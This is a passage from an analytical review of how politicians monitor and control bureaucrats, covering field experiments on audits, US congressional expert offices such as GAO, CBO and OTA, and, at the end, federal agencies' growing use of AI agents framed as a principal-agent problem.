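Most of the theories predict that officials in the affected posts will become more responsive to the president, but their predictions about competence differ. In the earlier example based on Gailmard and Patty's model, where expertise costs 8 and is worth 5 a period, an official will still acquire it if the chance of keeping the job for a second period is at least 60%. Removing legal protection therefore does little harm to competence if officials think dismissal is unlikely, and much more if they expect every new president to replace senior officials.

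The order also requires agencies to set aside a separate pool of bonuses for these employees. In the same example, a bonus worth 1 would restore the incentive to learn for an employee with an even chance of staying, if only experts received it. If superiors give the bonuses to loyal staff instead, the pool will make the problem worse.

Fear of dismissal might also improve performance. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort*, a study of the Bush scoring system, proposes that agencies at odds with the president may work harder when he can monitor them, because they must satisfy sceptical overseers. Spenkuch and colleagues found the opposite for individual procurement officers, but those officers had strong job protection.

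Lewis's comparison of appointees and career managers does not apply directly, because the order leaves career staff in their posts, but it would become relevant if managers started to turn over as quickly as appointees do. Lewis also found that programmes whose heads served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others. This result is more relevant and suggests that some insulation from the president helps management. However, few programmes had such heads, and those that did may have differed in other ways.

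The best precedent for the federal order is Florida, which removed job protection from more than 16,000 mid-level state posts in 2001. Goehring (2025), in *Bureaucratic Departures After Civil Service Rollbacks*, found that departures rose about 18 months later. The study found no sign that influential employees were more likely to leave if they worked in agencies politically distant from the governor, a pattern one would expect if he had been removing opponents. If the federal order has a similar delay, departures would show little change before December 2027, so the lack of an early rise would be poor evidence that the order is harmless.

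The number of dismissals will be a bad guide in any case, because a low number could reflect either fearful obedience or a power the president is not using. Other records could separate the administration's account from its critics':

| What to measure | If the administration is right | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Past performance ratings of people dismissed | Mostly poor | Often good |
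| Party registration of people dismissed | Similar to that of other senior staff | Mostly the opposing party's |
| Experience of people who resign | No unusual losses | Long-serving experts leave |
| Contract overruns and delays in affected offices | Fall | Rise |
| Dismissals after the presidency next changes party | Few, for poor work | Many, soon after the inauguration |

The natural comparison is between listed posts and similar unlisted senior posts in the same department. But agencies chose which posts to list, and may have chosen those where they already expected trouble. Staff had also known since January 2025 that the change was coming, so some may have resigned before the order took effect. Wider cuts to the federal workforce during the same period also make the comparison harder.

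Researchers also need to know who holds the posts, but the list identifies only positions. Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*, reported in July that scant public documentation was hindering efforts to determine the order's scope. To match names to voter registrations, as Spenkuch and colleagues did, researchers would need OPM to release personnel records that identify both the employees and their new status.

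## Field experiments on monitoring and discretion

Agencies chose which posts to list under Schedule Policy/Career, and committees choose which agencies to question. The officials who face more monitoring therefore differ from those who face less, which makes the effects of monitoring hard to isolate. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random whom to monitor.

Suppose 200 of a government's 600 local officials would work honestly under any conditions. If a lottery sends auditors to half of the 600, each half will contain about 100 of them. The halves will also have similar skills, views and workloads on average, so any large difference in their later work probably comes from the audits. The researcher can therefore estimate the effect of the audits without knowing what the officials want, which was the information missing in the dispute over the Federal Trade Commission.

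If officials selected for audits by lottery behave the same as those not selected, the comparison alone does not show why. All the officials may have been obedient already, or the audits may have been too weak to deter anyone. To tell which, the researcher needs a measure of the officials' work that does not come from the officials themselves.

### Patrols and alarms on Javanese roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested both patrols and alarms in 608 villages in Java, Indonesia. Each village was about to surface a dirt road under a national programme, with a typical grant of $8,800. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers. Olken told 283 villages, chosen by lottery, that the central government's audit agency would definitely inspect their project. The others faced the usual audit risk of about 4%.

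A separate lottery selected some villages to receive hundreds of written invitations to the meetings where the team explained how it had spent the money. Javanese villagers rarely attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets them. Other villages received the invitations with an anonymous comment form attached, and an enumerator read out a summary of the comments at each meeting.

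To estimate what each road had really cost, engineers dug ten holes in it and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors collected prices and wages. Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material goes missing in honest construction. The table shows the share of reported spending on the main road items that the team could not account for:

| Treatment | Missing without it | Missing with it | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
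|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% | −8.5 |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% | −2.1 |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% | −2.2 |
| The same, sent through schools | 25.2% | 17.9% | −7.0 |
| The same, sent through neighbourhood heads | 25.2% | 27.8% | +2.5 |

The effect of audits on the roads alone is not quite statistically significant at the usual level. When Olken includes the roads' culverts and retaining walls, the effect rises to 9.1 points and becomes significant.

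The mere threat of an audit seems to have changed behaviour, as the theory of congressional dominance assumes, even though village officials are rarely prosecuted. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits took place, and villages that had already had one audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first.

In Banks's audit model, an audit that was certain to happen would end padding, because audits there always reveal the truth. The Indonesian auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural lapses, such as missing receipts, which do not prove theft. Penalties were also weak. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken's estimates imply that only about 6% of spending would go missing under an audit. Harsher penalties do not reduce lying in Banks's model, because the legislature responds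 by auditing less often. With the audit rate held fixed, as in Olken's experiment, the size of the penalty appears to matter.

Some of the corruption may have moved into hiring, since the auditors inspected accounts and construction but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, a large effect given that only 30% of households had any. Relatives may work harder, but Olken found that they also tended to get the better-paid jobs. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model of courts, an agency that must do more visible work similarly cuts back on the work its overseer cannot see.

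These audits, a form of patrol, saved more money than they cost, although patrols are supposed to be more expensive than alarms. An audit cost about $366 per village, including the time villagers spent at meetings, and reduced missing money by $468.

The invitations raised meeting attendance by about 40% but did little to reduce missing spending overall. They cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which accounted for most of the cost. A labourer who loses wages has a personal reason to complain, whereas the whole village shares the loss from a thin layer of gravel. Fire-alarm oversight leaves small, widely shared harms unreported for the same reason.

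The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schoolchildren took them home. Forms distributed by neighbourhood heads had more favourable ratings even though more money was missing in those villages, apparently because the heads had given them to supporters. An alarm is therefore much less useful if the officials it might expose can choose who raises it.

Olken's averages may understate how well alarms work without audits. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista 2020), which builds on the same experiment, found that participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but not in villages with one. Villagers may have left monitoring to the auditors, much as committees leave oversight to one another in Gailmard's model.

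### After the auditors leave

Brazil's anti-corruption programme provides evidence on whether an audit has a lasting effect. The federal government chooses municipalities by lottery and audits how they spent federal money. The lottery also helps with the commitment problem in Banks's model, because the government does not decide case by case whether an audit is worth the expense.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. This 8% is a proportional fall, whereas Olken's 8 percentage points amount to about 30% of the money that would otherwise have gone missing. The larger effect in Java is unsurprising because the villages knew an audit was coming, while previously audited Brazilian mayors could only guess at the chance of another.

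Avis and colleagues used a model of politicians' choices and attribute most of the fall in corruption to the fact that politicians saw a greater threat of penalties other than losing votes. In Java, where prosecution was unlikely, the approach of an election seemed to matter more. Both results fit the idea that audits work through the penalty officials have most reason to fear.

The estimate rests on a fairly small number of repeat audits. Varella (2020), in *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, reports 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so fewer than 300 were second or later audits. The measure of corruption also comes from the auditors, so some officials may have learned to hide corruption better instead of stealing less. Olken's measure, which relied on holes dug in the roads, is harder to manipulate.

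### When monitors have their own interests

Auditors are also agents and may have reasons to lie. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

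In a two-year experiment, Duflo and her colleagues arranged for a group of plants to no longer choose or pay their auditors, and for other inspectors to repeat some of the auditors' measurements as a check. Auditors then reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were breaking pollution limits. The better reports also led the plants to reduce their emissions.

Lupia and McCubbins's conditions for a believable alarm help explain the result. Suppose a client is worth 30 to an auditor and will drop any auditor who reports a violation. If back-checks catch one false report in five, the penalty must exceed 150 to make honesty more profitable than lying. When somebody else assigns the auditors and pays them a fixed fee, they no longer lose the client by reporting honestly, so even a small penalty can make lying unprofitable. Because the experiment changed assignment, pay and checking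 together, it does not show how much each contributed.

Monitors can also do harm without lying. In the Pakistani province of Punjab, officers who buy supplies for government offices need a monitor's approval. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020) worked with the provincial government on an experiment with 600 of these officers in 26 districts. The experiment shifted some authority over purchases from monitors to officers and offered bonuses for good performance.

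Greater autonomy alone reduced the prices officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Bonuses had little effect unless the monitor gave approvals without delay. An officer waiting for approval probably cannot do much to earn a bonus.

In the model by Bandiera and colleagues, monitors have their own biases, so the best division of authority depends on whether officers' or monitors' goals are closer to the organisation's. This extends the ally principle to monitors. It also means a principal can sometimes reduce slack by monitoring less.

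The result is compatible with Olken's, because Punjab's monitors approved purchases in advance, while the Javanese auditors checked spending afterwards. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the Punjab study, recommends giving officers more freedom and rigorously auditing their purchases afterwards. It also warns that greater autonomy might attract dishonest officers over time. The experiment could not test this, since it changed the authority of people already in the job.

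### Random inspections against inspectors' judgement

The same question arises when an overseer decides where to send inspectors. A fixed rule keeps inspectors from sparing their friends, but also from using what they know.

In another experiment in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for some plants in a sample of 960 (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random. An earlier version of the paper reports that plants in this group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. Their compliance improved only slightly, but the programme would have looked like a success in a study that measured only inspections and citations.

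The extra inspections seem to have achieved little because they went to the wrong plants. On its own, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection of a plant the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as an inspection of a randomly chosen one. This estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra inspections had little effect.

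The regulator's advantage is an example of the uncertainty principle, since a rule that ignores an expert's knowledge wastes it. Even the regulator's limited expertise was much better than none, but Duflo and colleagues judged its information on pollution to be poor and concluded that better monitoring would lower emissions.

Letting inspectors choose their own targets is not always best. Random inspection makes more sense when overseers are biased or know little about whom to suspect. Brazil's lottery, for example, protects against a government that would rather audit its opponents. In Java, the auditors visited every village in the treated group, so they did not have to choose among them. A regulator could also reserve a small share of its inspections for a lottery to find out what its inspectors are missing.

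### Politicians as overseers

The monitors in these experiments were mostly auditors, inspectors and accountants, whereas the theories of political control are about elected officials, who may not want to find anything wrong.

Raffler (2022), in *Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?*, worked with the Ugandan government to test this in 260 local governments. The local councillors fit Weber's description of a dilettante facing an expert quite well, with about ten years of education on average compared with the bureaucrats' seventeen. In 150 of these local governments, chosen by lottery, councillors received official local budget figures and training in how to monitor projects.

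Information by itself led councillors in the treated areas to ask for more financial documents, and they obtained somewhat more of them. In the first follow-up survey, however, Raffler found no clear rise in site visits or in penalties for contractors.

Over the whole study, the reform increased monitoring and improved services only where the local leadership was not aligned with the ruling party. In 178 of the 260 areas, that party held both the local and the district chair. Raffler argues that politicians in these areas fear uncovering mismanagement by their own side. Councillors there were also more likely to expect trouble in their next campaign if they spoke up about misallocated money.

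This result supports McCubbins and Schwartz's assumption that politicians watch agencies when it serves their careers. It also resembles the finding that Congress holds more oversight hearings under divided government. But the lottery assigned only the training, so party control was not random. The areas outside the ruling party's full control were also less ethnically diverse and had more people who had finished primary school, and these differences could explain part of the result.

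The best evidence on the effect of having several principals comes from a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers decide who gets which treatment. Officials run India's rural employment scheme, the largest employment programme in the world, in areas called blocks. Block boundaries often do not match those of electoral constituencies, so some officials answer to one state legislator and others to several.

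Gulzar and Pasquale (2017), in *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development*, found that India's rural employment scheme worked about 10% better where officials answered to a single politician. Their data covered 465,214 villages in 5,460 blocks, of which 2,076 crossed a constituency boundary and so had officials answering to more than one politician. They also compared villages on either side of the borders between split and unsplit blocks, since neighbouring villages should be alike in most other ways. The gap was between 7% and 11% whether they looked within 5 kilometres of a border or within 50. When they measured the total number of days worked, the border comparison still showed a gap of about 6%, but the simpler comparison of all villages showed no clear difference.

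The result is what Gailmard's model predicts when the temptation to leave monitoring to somebody else outweighs the benefit of an extra monitor. It also supports the view that additional overseers can weaken oversight more firmly than the survey of American executives does. The gap was smaller where politicians could claim credit for improvements, which also suggests that their incentives caused it. Gulzar and Pasquale acknowledge that conflicting instructions from several politicians could also explain the gap. In that case, the politicians might be monitoring more than a single one would, but less effectively.

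Dutta, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth*, used the same mismatch of boundaries but found that areas with more politicians had more new firms and lower unemployment. The two studies' findings could both hold if politicians who share an area neglect joint programmes but also find it harder to extract favours from businesses.

A bigger potential problem for Gulzar and Pasquale is that having several politicians may be good for local businesses, which could mean fewer people need the government's jobs. A low number of days worked would then partly reflect a healthier economy. A survey of people who wanted work under the scheme and could not get it would help distinguish weak demand from poor administration.

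### Policy disagreements and unmeasurable work

Almost all of these experiments study slack or theft, such as a village team stealing gravel from a road project, rather than drift, in which agents disagree with the principal about what a project is for. A test of drift would need to vary what the principal wants. For example, a government might give randomly chosen offices different priorities and see which ones followed them. It is much harder to imagine Congress randomizing its oversight of national agencies.

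The size of the effects may not carry over to national agencies either. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% is a bigger change than adding one more report on an agency that inspectors general already audit regularly. Officials and monitors can also adapt. Olken warns that villages might find it easier to bribe auditors they saw repeatedly, and suggests rotating auditors. His experiment lasted about a year, which was too short to test this.

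Another difficulty is that the governments in these experiments had agreed to cooperate. Random assignment shows the effects of monitoring but not whether a principal would have chosen to monitor. Raffler's result suggests that this matters a good deal, because many politicians did little with the new information they were given.

The experiments are least informative about agents with a true information monopoly, because none of them tested an agent whose work its overseer could not assess at all. Olken could dig up a road, and Duflo and her colleagues could measure chimney emissions. Nobody can check in the same way whether a national soot limit reflects the best reading of hundreds of medical studies. An auditor with no independent knowledge of the science could confirm only that the agency had kept its files in order, much like the Indonesian auditors who found missing receipts.

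## Case histories: agency expertise and the expert offices legislatures built

Politicians who cannot judge an agency's work themselves may defer to the agency or hire their own experts. American history has well-documented cases of both.

### Officials with a following

Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) makes the strongest historical case that expertise gives officials power over politicians. It covers the Post Office and the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior from 1862 to 1928. Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when politicians defer to what its officials want, even though the politicians would have preferred a different policy or none. He argues that autonomy requires officials to have their own aims, the ability to carry them out, and a good reputation among groups that otherwise have little in common.

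Harvey Wiley, the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist, campaigned against adulterated food for more than twenty years while Congress repeatedly failed to pass bills against it. He supplied evidence to women's clubs, doctors and state food inspectors. In 1902 he began feeding preservatives to volunteers, whom newspapers called the Poison Squad. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 gave his bureau the job of testing suspect products. The Post Office also won a savings bank in 1910 despite opposition from bankers, and a parcel service in 1912 despite opposition from express companies.

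Another Agriculture Department official, Seaman Knapp, built a network of demonstration farms in the South, and from 1906 a Rockefeller charity paid for much of it. Congress could not cut that money from the budget. In 1914 Congress extended the scheme to the whole country and barred the department from taking the charity's funds.

The Interior Department also employed experts, but in Carpenter's account it lacked stable leadership and broad support and gained much less autonomy.

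This kind of power differs from drift through hidden information because the officials hid very little. Congress could see the food tests and the farms, and it voted for the laws. Suppose a senator would gain 10 from blocking a food law but lose 15 in support by opposing a popular bureau. He will vote for the law even if he knows everything the bureau knows.

Principal-agent theorists reply that a senator who votes for a law because his constituents want it is behaving as their models assume. Deferring to a competent agency may also be ordinary delegation under the uncertainty principle. And politicians did act against officials they disliked. In 1907 western senators used a rider to stop the president from creating new forest reserves in six states. President Theodore Roosevelt and his chief forester, Gifford Pinchot, set aside about 16 million acres before Roosevelt signed the bill, but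 the ban then took effect, and President Taft fired Pinchot in 1910. Pinchot's earlier success may only show what an agency gains when its principals disagree, since he had Roosevelt's support.

Rural mail delivery, one of Carpenter's main examples, is open to the same dispute. Congress first voted money for a trial in 1893, but the postmaster general refused to spend it. Samuel Kernell and Michael McDonald, in *Congress and America's Political Development* (1999), found that new routes went disproportionately to districts where they could help House Republicans win re-election.

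Wiley's case is harder for the theorists to explain away, because his campaign began long before Congress acted. A roll call on the food law would look the same whether legislators had already wanted the law or Wiley had made it too politically damaging to reject. The main advantage of case histories over statistics is that dated letters, draft bills and petitions can show who proposed a policy first and who gave way, but a case history doesn't establish how common such cases are. Carpenter studied three departments in a period when Congress had few expert staff, and historians remember Wiley and Pinchot partly because they were unusual.

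### What a second estimate is worth

A legislature with its own experts can do a good deal to weaken an agency's information monopoly, though it would not have been able to resist Wiley's allies. In Niskanen's model, an agency with a unit cost of 60 sells the legislature 40 inspections for their full value to the legislature. If a rival office knows only that an inspection costs between 50 and 70, the legislature can safely offer 70 each for 15 inspections, because that price is sure to cover the agency's costs. The legislature then gains 225 instead of nothing, even though the rival office still knows much less than the agency.

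A rough estimate also helps a legislature that disagrees with an agency about policy. In the standard delegation model, a legislature that decided alone lost 3 on average, so it did better to accept an agency with a bias of 1.5 and lose 2.25. If an outside study removes half of the legislature's uncertainty, it loses only 1.5 by deciding alone. To keep the decision, the agency must now bring the outcome within about 1.2 of the legislature's ideal point.

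A rival office's estimate is worth much less if it depends on the agency's own data. An agency that reports a cost of 80 when the true cost is 60 will mislead the office if it builds its model on that figure. The estimate is also useless if legislators ignore it. The rival office is itself an agent, and its bias may depend on who appoints its head.

Legislative expertise and delegation can increase together, because giving an agency more authority can lead a legislature to gather more information of its own. Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty (2005) show this in *Whose Ear (or Arm) to Bend?*, using a model in which an interest group that knows the facts can lobby an agency, the legislature or neither. If the group does not lobby an agency that has the power to act, the legislature may infer that the facts matter a great deal and spend resources to investigate them.

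Congress has built three offices that could supply a second estimate:

| Office | Years | Who chooses its head | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Since 1921 | The president, with the Senate's approval | Audits and legal decisions |
| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | 1972–1995 | A board of legislators, half from each party | Studies of science and technology |
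| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | Since 1974 | Leaders of the House and Senate | Budget forecasts and cost estimates |

### The Congressional Budget Office

Until the 1970s, Congress relied mainly on the president's budget office for estimates of government spending and the cost of new programmes. The 1974 law that restricted impoundment also created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to end this dependence.

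President Clinton's health plan severely tested the office in 1994. The administration expected the plan to cut the deficit by about $59 billion over six years, but CBO expected it to add about $74 billion. CBO also concluded that the plan's compulsory insurance premiums belonged in the federal budget, which made the plan look like a huge expansion of government. Democrats controlled both chambers and had appointed CBO's director, so partisan loyalty cannot explain CBO's findings.

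The plan failed that year, but insurers and small businesses opposed it and Democrats were divided, so nobody can say how much the estimate contributed. CBO's everyday influence is even harder to measure. To get a better estimate, sponsors often redesign a bill before introducing it, and a count of bills that failed after a bad estimate would miss those changes.

CBO is useful to Congress even if its forecasts are no better than the White House's, because a president can no longer choose the only number in the debate. CBO's own reviews have found that its economic forecasts are about as accurate as the administration's.

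### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 studies for congressional committees. In 1983 it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. Also in 1988, OTA warned that the software for President Reagan's planned missile defence system might fail catastrophically in its first use in war. The Pentagon had a near-monopoly on information about missile defence. OTA weakened that monopoly by bringing in outside computer scientists, but it still needed the Pentagon's data, and parts of its report remained secret.

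Republicans won Congress in 1994 after promising to cut its running costs, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed the following year. OTA cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of spending on the legislative branch. Critics complained that its studies duplicated other work and often took too long to influence a bill. Some conservatives also resented its reports on missile defence.

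Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA was also vulnerable because it answered to both parties and protected itself by staying neutral, which left it with many satisfied users but few members who would fight for it. Unlike Wiley, OTA had expertise without a following. Its closure does not prove that Congress lost information it needed, since other bodies could have supplied the same advice if the critics were right about duplication.

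Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. House appropriators included $6 million for this in 2019, but the version negotiated with the Senate left it out. GAO set up a larger science and technology team that year instead. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown 2026) lists 44 technology assessments since then, some of them unfinished.

### GAO's money and staff

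GAO is much larger than either of the other offices and spends at least 95% of its resources on work that Congress requests or the law requires. It has also become more exposed to politics since it began finding that the Trump administration had withheld funds unlawfully.

The House committee originally proposed giving GAO about $415 million for 2026, a cut of nearly half, though FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* puts the cut at 40%. Congress instead gave GAO $811.9 million, the same as in 2025. Because costs rose, GAO still had to shrink, from the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in 2025 to 3,353 in 2026. It expects to have 3,210 in 2027 even if it gets the 5.9% increase it requested.

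Almost 200 people left GAO after the funding fight. The worst losses were in the group that runs its computer systems, not among the specialists who assess new technology for Congress. These losses may still hurt GAO's work for Congress, because Brown, the acting head, hopes that better computer systems and AI will help a smaller staff keep up with Congress's requests.

GAO's next budget is also in dispute. The House Appropriations Committee proposed a 25% cut in May 2026, while Senate Republicans offered the full $860 million that GAO wanted in a November draft (Heller 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). Current funding runs out on December 11.

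If budget threats work as signals, GAO might have become more cautious. It kept finding violations, including one in September 2026, so the threats do not seem to have silenced it. They could still have influenced which inquiries it started, and its published decisions would not reveal that.

GAO's critics argue that it gives poor value. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (2026) points out that GAO's latest return of $68 per dollar was well below its ten-year average of $116, and that GAO was slow to carry out reforms Congress had ordered. The second complaint is stronger, because GAO counts savings only after Congress or an agency acts on its advice. A lower return could therefore mean that its audits got worse or that Congress and agencies acted on less of its advice. GAO estimates that its outstanding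 recommendations could save another $132 billion to $251 billion.

Other evidence suggests that Congress neglects the advice it pays for. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* summarises a study by Elaine Kamarck, who complains that legislators disregard GAO's list of high-risk programmes. She proposes a new office to collect warnings from all the auditors each year in time for the budget. The office would help if legislators cannot keep track of the warnings, but not if they see little political reward in acting on them.

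GAO also depends on the executive branch for information. The budget office's general counsel has told GAO that his office will cooperate only if an inquiry does not unduly impede the president's agenda, according to CREW's *The changing of GAO’s guard*. In the library agency case, GAO could use public payment records instead, but no such records exist for most internal decisions.

### Who should choose the watchdog?

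Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as comptroller general, the head of GAO, ended on December 29, 2025. Orice Williams Brown, a career official, has run the office since. By law, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties must recommend at least three candidates to the president. It did so for all three appointments since 1980, although in 1998 and 2010 the parties could not agree and sent separate lists. President Clinton settled the 1998 dispute by picking a name on both lists.

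The commission never met in 2026. On November 16 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland to lead GAO. Ueland is a senior official at the White House budget office, which has repeatedly clashed with GAO over withheld funds. A Senate committee approved him 8 to 7 on December 1 (Bracken 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). The full Senate had not voted by early December, and Democrats take control of Congress in January. The Republican senator Thom Tillis had blocked an attempt to confirm Ueland and other nominees in a single vote (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*).

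Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee, responded to complaints about the process by saying that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and could have sent their own list (Krawzak 2026, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*). Russell Vought, Ueland's superior, accuses GAO of changing its legal views depending on which party holds the White House, but GAO cleared the administration in some cases in 2025, which fits poorly with that charge. Ueland told senators he would not be a "stooge", but 540 former GAO employees warned that Congress would stop trusting findings from an office that one party regards as partisan.

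Who chooses the comptroller general may matter for the same reason as in Gujarat, where pollution auditors became more honest when plants no longer chose and paid them. The comparison is partial because a president cannot dismiss a comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term and cannot be reappointed. These protections reduce the incentive to please the president, but they don't stop him from nominating someone who already agrees with him, and they would make that person hard to replace. Congress can remove a comptroller general by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

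The *Legislative Branch Independence Act* (2025), introduced in the House by Representative Ed Case, would let Congress appoint and remove the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), without the president. Newhouse's *Congress — not the president — should appoint the next GAO head* (2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right also called for Congress to make the appointment in September 2026. In June, the House had passed a bill that would give congressional leaders control over the heads of the Library of Congress and the Government Publishing Office. The bill left out GAO, which First Branch Forecast's *Big Changes for the Library of Congress and Government Publishing Office* calls a missed opportunity.

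A comptroller general chosen by Congress alone would be a closer ally of Congress, but might lose the power to sue over withheld funds. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that officials whom Congress appoints may not bring lawsuits to enforce federal law.

### Do better-staffed legislatures have more control?

Comparisons between legislatures can show whether the American offices fit a wider pattern. In *Parliaments and Coalitions* (2011), Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg studied coalition governments, in which each party has to trust the other parties' ministers to draft bills. Parliaments with strong committees, as in Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, rewrote bills more heavily when the coalition parties disagreed about them, while the weaker parliaments of France and Ireland did not. This is good evidence that capacity lets legislators check a minister's draft, though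 it does not show what civil servants did after a bill became law.

Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower examined American presidents' executive orders from 1905 to 2013 in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016). Before the mid-1940s, when Congress had few professional staff, presidents issued more orders when the other party controlled Congress. Afterwards, they issued fewer under those conditions. Congress's capacity is a plausible explanation for the change, but the Second World War and the Administrative Procedure Act also changed the government at about the same time.

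In the American states, Huber and Shipan found that distrustful legislatures write detailed laws only if they have the capacity, but this doesn't show whether agencies follow those laws. Term limits offer a more direct test, since in most states voters rather than legislators imposed them, by referendum. John Carey and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and reported in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006) that the limits had shifted power towards governors and agencies. This evidence rests on legislators' own impressions, and term limits reduce legislators' experience rather than their staff.

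Boushey and McGrath counted rules instead of asking legislators and found that state agencies issued more rules where the executive branch had become more professional relative to the legislature. As with rulemaking under gridlock, the count cannot show whether agencies were exploiting weak overseers or filling in for them.

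## AI systems as the agent: survey experiments, evaluations and early deployments

US federal agencies are increasingly using AI, and each year they list their uses in a public inventory. The 2025 inventory, which the president's budget office (OMB) published on April 14, 2026, contains 3,611 uses. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

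Many AI systems are ordinary tools, but some can act as agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) describes an AI agent as a system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. An official who delegates work to such a system faces much the same problems of hidden information and hidden action that Congress faces with the EPA.

### What agencies have delegated so far

The inventory has grown quickly, though estimates differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it started to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed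 government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

Agencies classify 445 of the uses as "high-impact", meaning that the system's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. Veterans Affairs has 215 of these, Justice 114 and Homeland Security 55, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*.

Agencies decide for themselves which AI uses to label as risky. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had labeled risky in 2024 but not in 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency justified the change by saying that the system was not the principal basis for a decision. An agency could say this even if its officials nearly always followed the system's advice, so the label is a poor guide to how much authority the agency has handed over.

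The inventory also excludes the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. More than 85% of its entries for high-impact uses in operation lack some required information on matters such as testing, monitoring and appeals. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, call the lack of transparency troubling because agencies plan to hand sensitive functions to AI. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) tracked the growth at 11 agencies but also relied on their inventories. GAO had earlier told 15 agencies to complete or correct theirs.

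AI agents can already do longer and more complicated work than most of these uses probably require. In a June progress report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described agents that recreated complex computer programs without seeing the original code, which would take a person weeks.

### An agent without a career

The predictions in this part are mostly inferences from models of human agents. The incidents happened in tests run by developers and evaluators, not in agencies' daily work.

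Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that most of the standard assumptions of principal-agent theory fit AI. An AI system has no self-interest, but biased training data or a badly stated objective can lead it to decisions that differ from what the principal wants. Information can be hidden without anyone concealing it, because even trained administrators may be unable to follow how the system reached a decision.

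An AI system has no salary or career, so bonuses and the fear of dismissal do not motivate it as they motivate an official. In Gailmard and Patty's model, the legislature must accept policy drift to obtain expertise. It need not do so with an AI system, which arrives with much of its expertise. The system could therefore offer something close to the neutral competence that Gailmard and Patty thought almost unattainable, if somebody could verify its neutrality. A government can still reward or punish the developer, but this affects the system's work only if the developer then changes the system.

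An AI agent is also harder for the principal to dismiss. Wuttke and colleagues point out that an agency that replaces its staff with AI loses the expertise it would need to take the work back. Suppose a system's mistakes cost an agency 10 a year more than its former staff's did, and hiring and training new staff would cost 60. A manager who expects to leave within six years has no reason to switch back. Many agencies also depend on outside companies. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the systems now in operation for which agencies disclosed how the work was done.

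To apply the ally principle, a principal must estimate the agent's bias. A legislature can roughly judge an official's preferences from party registration, earlier jobs or past decisions. It has no comparable record for an AI system's preferences, meaning the outcomes its training leads it to favour.

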